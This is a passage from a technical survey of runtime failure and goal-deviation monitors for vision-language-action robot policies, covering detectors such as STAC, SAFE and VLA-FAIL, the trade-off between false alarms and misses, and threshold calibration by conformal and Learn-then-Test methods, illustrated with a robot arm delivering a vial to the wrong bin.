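Here *k* is the number of actions the robot executes before predicting again, *j* is the number of chunks it has replaced so far, and *D* is a statistical distance. π̄ and π̃ are the distributions of the old and new predictions over the stretch where they overlap. In simulation, Agia and colleagues ran 50 successful rollouts per task and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the final scores. At most about 5% of similar successful rollouts should then cause a false alarm.

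In one simulated task, two mobile robots had to close a box. When the box's dimensions were outside the range in the demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 41% of rollouts. STAC flagged 99% of the failures and only 7% of the successes. Three detectors that measured how far the robots' observations lay from those in successful rollouts caught every failure but also flagged every success.

STAC did much worse on failures in which the policy stuck to its plan, catching 44% of them. Some of these detections may reflect the length of the rollout more than disagreement. STAC's sum of distances can only grow, so a rollout that runs longer than the successful ones can cross the threshold without any unusual distances.

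Agia and colleagues cite a policy that confidently places an object in the wrong location as a failure outside STAC's scope. In the vial example, each new chunk would continue the previous one's reach for the right-hand bin, so the score would look the same as for a correct delivery.

### Distance from familiar data

Another way to detect failure is to learn what successful rollouts look like and treat large departures from them as suspicious. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier project, FAIL-Detect, as a systematic comparison of detectors for policies trained on a single task. The two best detectors in that comparison, LogpZO and RND, both use a neural network to model the data distribution and give high scores to states outside it.

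This is harder with a VLA, which regularly encounters new objects, scenes and instructions. A policy can still succeed in an unfamiliar situation, as in the successful rollouts with the resized box.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, combine a familiarity score with a cheaper consistency check. Their method requires no failed rollouts, which are costly and sometimes dangerous to collect. The familiarity score uses the network's last-layer features, with one feature vector *f*ₘ for each action *m* in the chunk. A single pass over the training data gives the mean μₘ and covariance Σₘ of each vector. The score is the largest squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the mean relative to the normal spread in that direction:

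$$s_t=\max_m\;(f_m-\mu_m)^\top\,\Sigma_m^{-1}\,(f_m-\mu_m)$$

Policies such as π0.5 start each prediction from random noise, which also affects the features. Seligmann and colleagues always use the same noise sample when computing this score, so changes in the score come from the observation.

The consistency check compares each chunk the policy produces with the previous one, so it needs no extra samples. It averages the gaps between the two predicted paths and divides by how far the gripper is due to move, because a gap of 1 cm matters more in a slow, precise movement than in a fast one. It then smooths the result over time, since a single change of plan is normal. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either score crosses its threshold. Computing both scores increased the time per prediction from 77 to 78 ms for π0.5 and from 136 to 139 ms for X-VLA, a smaller policy.

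On LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes, the best detector depended on the policy. The scores here are areas under the precision-recall curve, which are high when a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. With X-VLA, STAC scored 1.00 and VLA-FAIL 0.94, although VLA-FAIL usually raised its alarm earlier. With π0.5, STAC scored 0.45 and VLA-FAIL 0.72. The consistency score worked well for jerky movements, while the familiarity score was better when the policy kept repeating the same attempt or fell back on "default" actions that did not fit the scene.

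The last of these is a hopeful sign for goal monitoring, because π0.5 did something close to falling back on a default when it carried out the familiar task instead of the requested one. The features also depend on the instruction, so the detector could flag a reach for the right bin as unusual when the instruction says "left bin". But if most demonstrations ended at the right bin and the policy largely ignores the instruction, the features during the wrong delivery may be among the most familiar. Seligmann and colleagues warn that VLA-FAIL can miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores an instruction, and suggest adding a VLM for such cases.

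### Learning from failed rollouts

SAFE trains a classifier on examples of success and failure. For each prediction, it takes the VLA's last-layer features, just before the network turns them into an action, and combines them into one vector *e*. Gu and colleagues first plotted these vectors in two dimensions for π0-FAST, a variant of π0. Failing rollouts from different tasks fell in the same region, which they call the "failure zone", so a detector trained on some tasks might also work on others. In one rollout, the features stayed outside this region until the robot dropped a pot, and then moved into it.

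There are two versions of the detector, both small. SAFE-MLP passes each vector through a two-layer network *g*, squeezes the output to a value between 0 and 1 with the function σ, and adds up the values over time. SAFE-LSTM uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps. For SAFE-MLP, the score and the training loss are:

$$s_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big),\qquad L=\sum_i\Big[y_i\sum_t (t-s_t)+(1-y_i)\sum_t s_t\Big]$$

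The label *y* is 1 if rollout *i* failed and 0 if it succeeded. Training pushes the detector's value at every step towards 1 in failed rollouts and towards 0 in successful ones. Nobody has to mark when the failure began, but the detector also learns to treat the normal steps before that point as failures.

The main tests used LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks with 50 rollouts each. Gu and colleagues picked seven tasks at random as "seen" and kept the other three "unseen", then repeated this with different splits. They trained the detector on 60% of the rollouts from the seen tasks and used the remaining 40% to tune it and set its threshold. Another test, in the simulator SimplerEnv, used three seen tasks and one unseen task for each of two robots.

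LIBERO stops a rollout when the robot succeeds but lets a failing one run to the time limit, so a detector could separate the two without error just by counting steps. To prevent this, the researchers cut all rollouts of a task to the length of its shortest one before comparing scores.

The table gives each method's area under the ROC curve on unseen tasks. The curve plots the share of failed rollouts flagged against the share of successful rollouts flagged as the threshold varies. A perfect detector scores 100 and guessing scores 50. The token-uncertainty methods use the probabilities that the VLA assigns to its own action tokens. The nearest-neighbour method compares the current features with stored features from successful and failed rollouts.

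| Detector | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | π0, LIBERO-10 | π0 (reproduction), SimplerEnv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 73.5 | 80.4 | 73.3 | 84.8 | 78.0 |
| SAFE-LSTM | 72.5 | 84.5 | 71.1 | 80.1 | 77.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 69.5 | 84.6 | 70.3 | 71.3 | 73.9 |
| LogpZO | 52.9 | 83.1 | 73.2 | 74.7 | 71.0 |
| STAC | – | 85.3 | 47.9 | 62.2 | 65.1 |
| Token uncertainty, best variant | 53.8 | 69.4 | – | – | 61.6 |
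| Token uncertainty, worst variant | 50.0 | 58.6 | – | – | 54.3 |

The averages cover different sets of policies, so they are not fully comparable. On the two policies that all the token-uncertainty methods could handle, SAFE-MLP averaged 77.0, still well ahead of those methods, which averaged 54.3 to 61.6. On the three that STAC could handle, SAFE-MLP averaged 79.5 and STAC 65.1. Because sampling from a large VLA is slow, Gu and colleagues gave STAC only 10 samples per prediction, while its designers used 256. They also changed LogpZO to use the VLA's features and learn from failures as well as successes, so its score does not measure how well FAIL-Detect's original version would have done.

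SAFE was much weaker on a physical robot. The researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts for each of 13 tasks with a Franka arm, and kept three tasks unseen. On the unseen tasks, SAFE-MLP still did best, but no detector scored above 64. In the two-dimensional plot, the successful and failed rollouts were no longer clearly separated. Gu and colleagues suspect that the real tasks were too varied for their failures to have much in common.

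If a single robot's failures differ this much, a detector trained on dropped and missed objects may not flag a smooth delivery to the wrong bin. SAFE could learn to do so, because its features may reflect both the instruction and the movement, and its label counts a wrong delivery as a failure, but it would need such deliveries in its training data. Gu and colleagues mostly describe missed grasps, slipped objects, imprecise insertions, and arms that froze or moved erratically.

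### Finding the moment of failure

SAFE labels every step of a failed rollout as a failure, and two projects from 2026 try to correct this. On the bench, a wrong delivery would train SAFE to treat even the first lift of the vial as a failure, although a correct delivery begins with the same lift.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, use the same whole-rollout labels but ask less of each step. Their training compares a failed rollout with a successful one and requires only that the highest score in the failed rollout exceed the highest score in the successful one by a margin *m*:

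$$L_{\text{inter}}=\max\Big(0,\;\;m-\max_t s_t^{\text{fail}}+\max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\Big)$$

The detector must infer which step should get the high score. A second loss treats the sharpest rise in the score within each failed rollout as the start of the failure, and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it.

Park and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed rollouts flagged and the share of successful rollouts not flagged. Guessing gives 50%. They ran all the detectors in this table on the same unseen tasks. VLABench is another simulated benchmark.

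| Detector | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | π0, LIBERO-10 | π0.5, VLABench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-Seek | 83.4% | 89.2% | 71.3% |
| SAFE-MLP | 77.5% | 80.1% | 64.1% |
| LogpZO | 54.5% | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| STAC | 62.4% | 49.0% | 59.1% |

On a physical xArm 6 running π0.5, Hide-and-Seek reached 91.4% on unseen tasks with cubes and 97.2% on unseen kitchen tasks, compared with 79.7% and 87.8% for SAFE-MLP. The researchers trained their own detector with the failure label on every step, keeping the other settings the same, to isolate the effect of the labels. Its balanced accuracy fell by 19.4 percentage points on OpenVLA and 18.6 on π0.

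This approach partly suits goal deviations, since a wrong delivery also begins normally and goes wrong at a particular point. But it can find that point only if the features change there. If the policy treats the right-hand bin as the normal destination, its features may not rise sharply at any point.

In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) have people mark the start of the failure, but only in a few rollouts. They count a step as a failure once the robot no longer makes meaningful progress towards the task. Their examples include missing the target, getting stuck, moving unpredictably, and taking actions inconsistent with the intended task. The last example would cover reaching for the wrong bin, so of these detectors' labelling rules, this one is the closest to goal monitoring.

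The training procedure may waste this advantage. To save labour, Ma and colleagues first train the detector on automatic labels based on how much successive chunks disagree and how large the movements are. They chose these signals because a failing robot often freezes, jerks about or keeps changing its plan. People then label each step of the rollouts the detector is most uncertain about, and training continues on these labels. Ma and colleagues report that this improved detection of both failed rollouts and failing steps for three VLAs on LIBERO-10.

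A smooth reach for the wrong bin would probably receive an automatic label close to "normal". The detector would then tend to be confident about the rollout and not send it to a person for labelling. To catch goal deviations, an engineer could have people label some of them regardless of the detector's uncertainty.

### What the label "failed" mixes together

None of these scores measures how well a detector catches a wrong goal, because the label "failed" covers both goal deviations and capability failures. A detector can do very well on one kind of failure and badly on the other, and its overall score depends mainly on which kind is more common in the test.

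Suppose 100 rollouts fail on the bench. In 90, the arm freezes or drops the vial, and in the other ten it delivers the vial to the wrong bin. One detector ranks all 90 capability failures above every success but does not separate the ten wrong deliveries from successes. Its area under the ROC curve is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95. A perfect goal monitor ranks the ten wrong deliveries above every success but gives the other 90 failures the same scores as successes, because the arm was pursuing the right goal. Its area under the curve is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 55, no better than that of the weakest token-uncertainty method.

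In the usual tests, wrong deliveries may be even rarer than one in ten. In Srivastava and Aqlan's experiments, OpenVLA never completed a wrong task under ordinary instructions. On LIBERO-10, Gu and colleagues saw OpenVLA mostly freeze or shake mid-task, while π0-FAST's arm moved into strange positions and out of the camera's view. These are capability failures, so the results in both tables probably measure how well the detectors recognise a robot that can't carry out its task, which is useful but different from recognising one that is pursuing the wrong goal.

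A fair test needs failures in which the robot competently performs the wrong task. Jiang and colleagues' experiments produced many such failures, because the policies usually still picked up the original object after the instruction named a different one. An engineer could run each detector on these rollouts and on rollouts with the original instruction, where the same movement is correct. The robot's behavior would look much the same in both sets, so a detector could tell them apart only by relating the movement to the instruction.

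### Comparing the video with the instruction

A VLM can make that comparison directly because it receives the task in words along with the video. The other half of Sentinel uses a VLM this way. Agia and colleagues give it a description of the task, the camera images so far, the time elapsed and the time limit, and ask it to reason step by step before answering "ok" or "failure". They include the time limit because a slow robot and a stuck one can look alike partway through a task.

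The VLM needs video to detect failures. In the box-closing task, GPT-4o flagged every rollout as a failure, including the successes, when it received only one image. With video, it caught 77% of the failures and correctly passed 91% of the successes. STAC did better, at 99% and 94% respectively, because most of the failures were erratic movements that are hard to see on video.

STAC alone caught 44% of the failures in which the policy stuck to its plan. Combining the two halves raised this to 93% and increased the false positive rate by 7%. In a small test in which a real robot pushed a chair, STAC caught eight of ten failures, with one false alarm in ten successes. GPT-4o caught nine with no false alarms, and together they caught all ten with one false alarm.

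Even the 93% does not measure goal monitoring. Agia and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task, so no robot had a second task to carry out by mistake. They caused failures by changing the size or position of objects, and the robots mostly stalled or drifted away. A VLM that recognises a robot standing still beside a box may not be able to tell which of two similar bins a gripper is heading for.

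Speed is another obstacle. GPT-4o took 14.0 seconds on average to respond, while an arm can cover the 60 cm to either bin in a few seconds. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because they assume a robot that consistently fails to make progress does not need urgent intervention. This assumption is reasonable for a stalled robot but not for one making rapid progress on the wrong task.

Smaller VLMs respond faster. Park and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B, which fits on a single graphics card, judge OpenVLA's rollouts on LIBERO-10. It took 2.343 seconds per step and reached a balanced accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 0.001 seconds and 84.3% for Hide-and-Seek. The scoring put the VLM at a disadvantage because a whole rollout counted as failed if the VLM judged even one frame a failure, which made false alarms more likely in longer rollouts.

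GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Qwen3-VL-8B is small, so a current frontier model would probably judge more accurately. But it would still have to wait until the routes to the two bins separate, as a goal recogniser does.

### Holding back an action until its condition is met

A monitor can check the result of each stage before the robot moves on, instead of judging the whole task. *CommitFlow* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines a stage's "semantic commitments" as the physical conditions it must establish or maintain. For example, when one robot arm hands an object to another, the first arm may let go only once the second has a firm grip. A VLA can move on too early because it has issued the command to grip, even if the grip failed.

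CommitFlow starts from a template for each kind of stage, which names the objects, the role of each arm, the required conditions and the actions that depend on them. A recurrent network takes in recent colour and depth images together with the joint positions. It estimates the current stage and event, and the probability that the robot is holding, supporting, touching or releasing an object. The monitor then compares these estimates and the measured positions with the template, and gives each part of the next action chunk one of three permissions:

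- **Keep**, if the movement can go ahead unchanged.
- **Correct**, if a small adjustment could restore a missing condition, such as the alignment between the gripper and an object.
- **Hold**, if the movement depends on a condition that the robot has not yet met.

A second network proposes the corrections, and the system applies the weakest one predicted to work. It then takes new measurements before allowing any action it has held back. The network's estimate of the stage cannot override an unmet condition, so the gripper stays closed even if that estimate wrongly places the robot at the release stage.

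For the vial, the template could require the gripper to be above the left bin before it opens. An arm that went to the right bin would then keep holding the vial. This enforces the rule **G**(*release* → *over_left*), with a learned network supplying some of the facts. The monitor doesn't need to guess the destination early, because the gripper can't open until the condition is met. It also gets the goal from the template rather than learning it from failed rollouts, so it suits goal consistency better than a detector trained on the label "failed". However, someone has to write a template for each kind of stage and link it to the correct objects, and the position estimates have to be accurate enough to tell the bins apart.

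Zhao and colleagues tested the monitor's perception on 1,971 frames from six recordings. Its macro-F1 score (the F1 score averaged equally over all categories) was 88.98% for recognising stages and 94.89% for recognising events. Across ten simulated two-armed tasks with 100 trials each, the full system succeeded in 75.9% of trials on average, which they give as a 22.7% improvement over π0.5 alone. Much of that gain may come from correcting misalignments and early releases, which are mostly failures of skill. None of these figures measures how often the monitor stopped an arm that was competently carrying out the wrong task.

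## How are false alarms traded against missed deviations?

Most of the monitors described so far output a number at each step, such as the probability of the forbidden bin or a failure score. An engineer has to choose the threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. A lower threshold keeps more vials out of the wrong bin but also stops more good deliveries.

### One threshold, two error rates

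A rollout either deviates from the specification or is acceptable, and the monitor either raises an alarm or stays silent. This gives four possible outcomes:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Deviating rollout | True alarm | Miss |
| Acceptable rollout | False alarm | Correct silence |

The detection rate, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of deviating rollouts in which the monitor raises an alarm. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable rollouts in which it raises one. Either rate is easy to perfect alone, since a monitor can reach a TPR of 100% by always raising an alarm or an FPR of 0% by never raising one.

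Lowering the alarm threshold catches more deviations but also stops more acceptable rollouts, because the scores of the two kinds of rollout overlap. Suppose the highest score in a rollout follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centered on 0 for acceptable rollouts and on 2 for deviating ones. Changing the threshold only moves the monitor along the same ROC curve, so reducing both false alarms and missed deviations requires a score that separates the two kinds of rollout better.

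The best point depends on what each error costs. If a share π of rollouts deviates, the expected cost per rollout at threshold *h* is:

$$\text{cost}(h)=\pi\,\big(1-\text{TPR}(h)\big)\,c_{\text{miss}}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}(h)\,c_{\text{false}}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 rollouts, of which 20 deviate. The penalty is 1 unit for a false alarm and either 10 or 50 units for a miss.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Misses | False alarms | Total cost, miss = 10 | Total cost, miss = 50 |
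|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 31% | 1.3 | 302 | 316 | 369 |
| 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 3.2 | 155 | 187 | 314 |
| 1.5 | 69% | 7% | 6.2 | 65 | 127 | 374 |
| 2.0 | 50% | 2.3% | 10.0 | 22 | 122 | 522 |
| 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 13.8 | 6 | 144 | 698 |

If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold in the table is 2.0, at which the monitor misses half the deviations. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the best threshold is 1.0. *SAFE* notes that in safety-critical settings a missed failure can be far more catastrophic than a false alarm, which would favour a low threshold.

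When the monitor outputs a probability *p* that the rollout is deviating, the rule becomes simpler. An alarm is worthwhile when the expected cost of silence, *p* × *c*ₘᵢₛₛ, exceeds the expected cost of an alarm, (1 − *p*) × *c*_false. This means:

$$p>\frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}}+c_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a missed deviation is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm once the probability of a deviation reaches about 9%. In the two-bin calculation, the probability that the forbidden bin was the goal had reached 15% when the gripper still had 32 cm to travel. Waiting for 95% would only make sense if a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a miss.

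The rule can also set the cutoff absurdly low. If a missed deviation is treated as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 2%, which is below the 5% prior in that calculation, so the monitor would stop the arm before it moved. This happens because the rule only compares raising an alarm now with never raising one. It leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence while the arm can still stop in time.

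### When deviations are rare

A monitor with good error rates can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 2% of 1,000 rollouts deviate, and the monitor has a 90% detection rate and a 10% false positive rate. It catches 18 of the 20 deviating rollouts, misses two, and raises false alarms on 98 of the 980 acceptable ones. Only 18 of its 116 alarms, about 16%, are true.

This share is called the positive predictive value, and it follows from Bayes' rule:

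$$P(\text{deviation}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

Lowering the false positive rate to 1% at the same detection rate raises the share of alarms that are true to about 65%. Raising that share to 90% would require a false positive rate of 0.2%. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.2%, an engineer would need about 1,500 acceptable rollouts with no false alarms.

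This problem is hard to see in published tests because they contain so many failures. In *SAFE*'s real-robot test, for example, half the rollouts were failures. If a detector had a 90% detection rate and a 10% false positive rate, 90% of its alarms would be correct there, compared with 16% on the bench.

A small error rate per check adds up. At 10 checks a second, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm per check means 3.6 false alarms an hour. Engineers therefore need to measure false alarms per rollout or per hour, not per check. *SAFE* measures them per rollout, using each rollout's highest score, so one brief spike in an otherwise good rollout counts as a false positive.

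### When people stop answering alarms

Someone has to check the robot after each alarm. If each check takes two minutes, the 98 false alarms in the example take up more than three hours per 1,000 rollouts. People who work with unreliable alarms tend to respond to them more slowly or not at all, which human-factors researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Machine operators sometimes disable a safeguard that keeps interrupting their work, for example by taping down the switch that detects an open guard door.

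False alarms can therefore cause missed deviations. Suppose the technician gets tired of false alarms and checks only half of all alarms, chosen at random. The monitor still detects 18 of the 20 deviations, but she finds only about nine. A stricter monitor that detects 14 and raises few enough false alarms for her to check every alarm would protect more vials. The expected-cost formula omits this effect because it assigns each false alarm the same cost, however many there are.

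The tests of VLA failure detectors compare alarms with labels on recorded rollouts. No operator has to respond to the alarms, so the tests do not show how high the false alarm rate could get before people began to ignore a robot's monitor.

### Waiting for more evidence

Sequential tests reduce false alarms by combining evidence from several checks. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known one, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. After each observation *x*, the monitor adds the logarithm of how much more likely that observation is in a deviating rollout than in an acceptable one:

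$$S_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\ell_i,\qquad \ell_i=\log\frac{p(x_i\mid\text{deviating})}{p(x_i\mid\text{acceptable})}$$

It raises an alarm when the sum reaches an upper limit, accepts the rollout when the sum reaches a lower limit, and otherwise keeps observing. For a false alarm probability *a* and a miss probability *b*, the limits are approximately:

$$\text{upper}=\log\frac{1-b}{a},\qquad \text{lower}=\log\frac{b}{1-a}$$

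Suppose a classifier reports ten times a second which bin the arm is heading for. Each report is correct 70% of the time, and the errors are independent. A report of the forbidden bin adds log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, to a running total, and a report of the permitted bin subtracts the same amount. For a false alarm probability of 1% and a miss probability of 10%, the limits on the total are 4.50 and −2.29. The monitor therefore raises an alarm once reports of the forbidden bin outnumber reports of the permitted bin by six, and accepts the rollout once they fall behind by three. If the arm is heading for the forbidden bin, a decision takes 13 reports on average, or 1.3 seconds.

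Reducing the false alarm probability from 1% to 0.01% raises the required lead from 6 to 11 and the average decision time to about 2.5 seconds. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, when observations are independent, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis.

However, the test assumes that a rollout is either deviating or acceptable from the start. An arm may head for the permitted bin and then turn, or it may lift the vial along a path shared by the routes to both bins. The test could accept the rollout during the lift and stop observing before the arm turns towards either bin.

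CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, handles changes that begin partway through. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial quality control. It uses the same evidence but never lets the total fall below zero:

$$C_t=\max\big(0,\;C_{t-1}+\ell_t\big),\qquad\text{alarm when } C_t\ge h$$

Normal behaviour therefore does not offset later deviations. If the arm moves in the right direction for three seconds and then turns, the total is still near zero and can rise quickly. The table shows the trade-off for the same classifier, where the threshold is the lead that reports of the forbidden bin must reach to trigger an alarm.

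| Required lead | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay after a deviation begins |
|---|---|---|
| 6 reports | 69 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| 8 reports | 6 minutes | 1.8 seconds |
| 10 reports | 35 minutes | 2.3 seconds |
| 12 reports | 3.2 hours | 2.8 seconds |

Each additional report multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.3 and adds a quarter-second of delay. At 20 cm per second, the arm moves 5 cm in that time, which matters on a 60 cm trip.

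Because real errors tend to come in clusters, false alarms would be more frequent than the table shows. Srivastava and Aqlan require a score to stay high for ten consecutive steps, which is a simpler way to demand persistent evidence. Unlike both sequential tests, this rule doesn't need a model of deviating rollouts. Engineers usually lack such a model for a learned failure score and set the threshold from past rollouts.

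### Deriving a threshold from successful rollouts

Max-conformal calibration uses only the highest score in each rollout. An engineer collects *n* successful rollouts that played no part in training the monitor and sorts their highest scores. For a false alarm target α, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest of these scores:

$$k=\big\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\big\rceil$$

A new successful rollout is exchangeable with the *n* old ones if their order carries no information. In that case, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking. With 50 old rollouts and a target false-alarm rate of 10%, *k* is 46, so the threshold is the 46th-lowest of the old scores. Five of the 51 places lie above it, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5/51, or 9.8%.

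The method needs enough successful rollouts to set a finite threshold for its target. With 12 successes and a target of 5%, *k* would be 13, but there are only 12 scores, so the threshold becomes infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm.

A single threshold is also a poor fit for scores that change over a rollout, as Park and colleagues argue. *SAFE*'s simpler detector adds up its outputs, so even a good rollout has a much higher score at the end than at the beginning. A threshold high enough to avoid false alarms at the end would leave the monitor almost unable to raise an alarm early on. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, which introduced FAIL-Detect, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of delay in STAC, which compares a running total with one fixed threshold. In nearly all their simulated tests, STAC's average detection time was later than the time a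 successful rollout took to finish.

Functional conformal prediction instead produces a threshold for each moment of the task. In outline, the engineer computes the mean score μₜ and the typical spread σₜ at each time *t* from one group of successful rollouts. For each rollout *i* in a second group, the engineer finds the largest excess over the mean, measured in units of the spread:

$$D_i=\max_t\frac{s_t^{(i)}-\mu_t}{\sigma_t},\qquad \delta_t=\mu_t+q\,\sigma_t$$

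Here *q* is the *k*-th smallest of the values *D*ᵢ, with *k* chosen as before. A new rollout crosses the threshold δₜ at some point only if its *D* is greater than *q*. The ranking argument applies to *D* just as it did to the highest score, so at most a share α of successful rollouts will cause a false alarm at any point, no matter how many checks the monitor runs.

The bound covers only false alarms, because it is calculated from successful rollouts alone. If the score were a random number, a monitor calibrated at 10% would still flag only about 10% of successful rollouts, but it would also catch only about 10% of wrong deliveries.

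The 10% false alarm rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. If an engineer happens to collect smoother rollouts than usual, the threshold will be too low and the monitor's false alarm rate will stay above 10%. With 80 successful rollouts, the rate exceeds 10% for nearly half of possible calibration sets.

### Thresholds in new conditions

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which a new task can violate. *SAFE* calibrated thresholds on familiar tasks and applied them to unseen ones. The false positive rate stayed close to its target in two of the five combinations of VLA and benchmark and exceeded it in the other three.

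Xu and colleagues saw a more extreme version on a physical robot with two Franka arms. They altered two of its tasks. When the robot had to fold a red towel, they crumpled the towel beforehand and put a blue spatula beside it. When it had to clean up a spill, they gave it a green towel, although it had trained only with white and grey ones. With thresholds calibrated under the original conditions, most detectors performed worse and at times flagged almost every successful rollout.

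Calibrating thresholds on successful rollouts from the altered setting helped, but it requires new rollouts whenever conditions change. In simulation, the original thresholds still worked without recalibration after a bump moved the camera up by 10 cm.

Xu and colleagues observe that many successful rollouts in the altered settings were slow or jerky, and suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. For goal consistency, an alarm on one of these rollouts would still be false, since a robot that folds the correct towel clumsily is pursuing the correct goal. They also found that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple signals, such as whether the gripper was open or closed, than on the images. Such a score would be of little use on the bench, where the gripper opens over either bin and only the image shows the difference.

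### Certifying both error rates

Setting a threshold with a guarantee on detections requires data from failed rollouts as well as successful ones. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) provides a general way to use both kinds. For each candidate threshold, it tests the null hypothesis that the threshold breaks at least one error limit, and it certifies the threshold only if the calibration data make that hypothesis sufficiently implausible.

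For each threshold, the engineer computes two p-values. One is the probability of seeing so few false alarms if the true false positive rate were at the limit. The other is the corresponding probability for misses. The larger of the two counts, so a threshold has to pass both tests. Because testing many thresholds gives many chances of a lucky pass, the procedure also limits the total probability of certifying any bad threshold to a chosen δ. The result is a set of certified thresholds Λ̂ such that:

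$$P\big(\text{FPR}(h)\le\alpha\ \text{ and }\ \text{TPR}(h)\ge\beta\ \text{ for every } h\in\hat\Lambda\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

The engineer can pick any threshold from the set. If the set is empty, the procedure returns no threshold because the data do not support the requested error rates.

Splitting δ equally among all thresholds would make each test very strict. With δ = 10% and 181 candidates, a threshold would need a p-value below about 0.06% to pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a less strict method that relies on neighbouring thresholds behaving alike. It starts at several points along the scale and, from each, tests one threshold after another until one fails. With 40 starting points, a threshold needs only a p-value below 0.25% to pass.

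A monitor must do much better in calibration than the rates the engineer wants to certify. Suppose there are 80 successful and 100 failed rollouts, and the engineer wants a false positive rate of at most 20% and a detection rate of at least 35%. To pass at the 0.25% significance level, the threshold may cause at most six false alarms (7.5%) and must catch at least 50 failures. If the false positive limit were 10%, it could cause only one false alarm.

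Angelopoulos and colleagues developed the method mainly on images, where data are plentiful. One test used 8,000 calibration images, whereas robot experiments rarely have that many labelled rollouts. In that test, they set limits on both the share of ordinary images wrongly rejected as unfamiliar and the share of accepted images whose predicted set of labels omitted the true one. At δ = 10%, the procedure exceeded the limits in about 10% of random data splits, as intended.

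### Detecting failures before they happen

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied Learn-then-Test to robots in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*. Their detector, VLA-TuG, uses a recurrent network to compute a failure score from a VLA's internal features. They released 3,180 labelled simulation rollouts from π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and also ran tests on a physical arm.

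Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled the videos and, for each failed rollout, marked the onset of the failure, defined as the earliest moment when the mistake became apparent or a human operator would have taken over. The labelling cost less than $50 in total. The labels make it possible to measure the early true positive rate, which is the share of failed rollouts in which the alarm comes no later than the onset.

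Podolinsky and colleagues trained the detector only on the part of each failed rollout up to the onset. They argue that the later steps show a rollout that has already failed rather than one that is about to fail. On LIBERO-X, a version of LIBERO with more varied tasks, other ways of labelling the steps reduced the early detection score by 24% to 50% on average. The difference was small on LIBERO-10.

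The score in the next table is the average early true positive rate over all false positive rates up to 40%. A perfect detector scores 100, and one that flags good and bad rollouts equally often scores at most 20. A "new combination" joins familiar elements, such as a skill and an object, in a way that did not occur in training.

| Test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, unseen tasks | SAFE-LSTM, unseen tasks | SAFE-MLP, unseen tasks |
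|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75.1 | 47.9 | 34.9 | 39.9 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 70.5 | 47.4 | 51.2 | 39.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new task | 67.9 | 40.2 | 40.4 | 42.3 |
| LIBERO-X, new combination | 67.0 | 47.0 | 41.2 | 46.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new skill | 67.8 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 23.5 |
| Physical robot, GR00T | 47.6 | 25.8 | 25.1 | 20.2 |

VLA-TuG had its clearest lead on new skills. In a test on a physical Kinova arm, with 399 rollouts across eight tabletop tasks, none of the detectors was much better than chance at early detection on unseen tasks. VLA-TuG had a small lead there, but SAFE-LSTM overtook it when the researchers moved each labeled failure time one second later.

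The LIBERO-X data are more relevant to goal monitoring than most failure datasets. In 37.0% of the failures, the robot acted on the wrong object, and in another 12.3% it took the right object to the wrong place. Some of these failures may be perception errors, but many probably fit the definition of a goal deviation. On the physical robot, 56.7% of failures were failed grasps, and only 1.2% involved the wrong object or place. As in the earlier tests, the scores in the table do not separate wrong goals from other failures.

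One simulated demonstration resembles the two-bin example. The robot had to place a bowl in the left compartment of a drainer, but the policy was taking it to the right-hand one. VLA-TuG raised an alarm before the bowl was in the wrong compartment. After a correction nudged the gripper to the left, the policy completed the task.

### What the certificates achieved

Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated VLA-TuG in 14 runs on LIBERO-X with δ = 10%, using 66 to 90 successful and 92 to 120 failed rollouts per run. For each false alarm target, they report the highest early detection target that Learn-then-Test could certify in at least half the runs. On familiar tasks, both targets held in every certified run. The table shows how often they held on unseen tasks, with max-conformal calibration for comparison.

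| False alarm target | Early detection target | Runs certified | False alarm target held, certified runs | Early detection target held, certified runs | False alarm target held, max-conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
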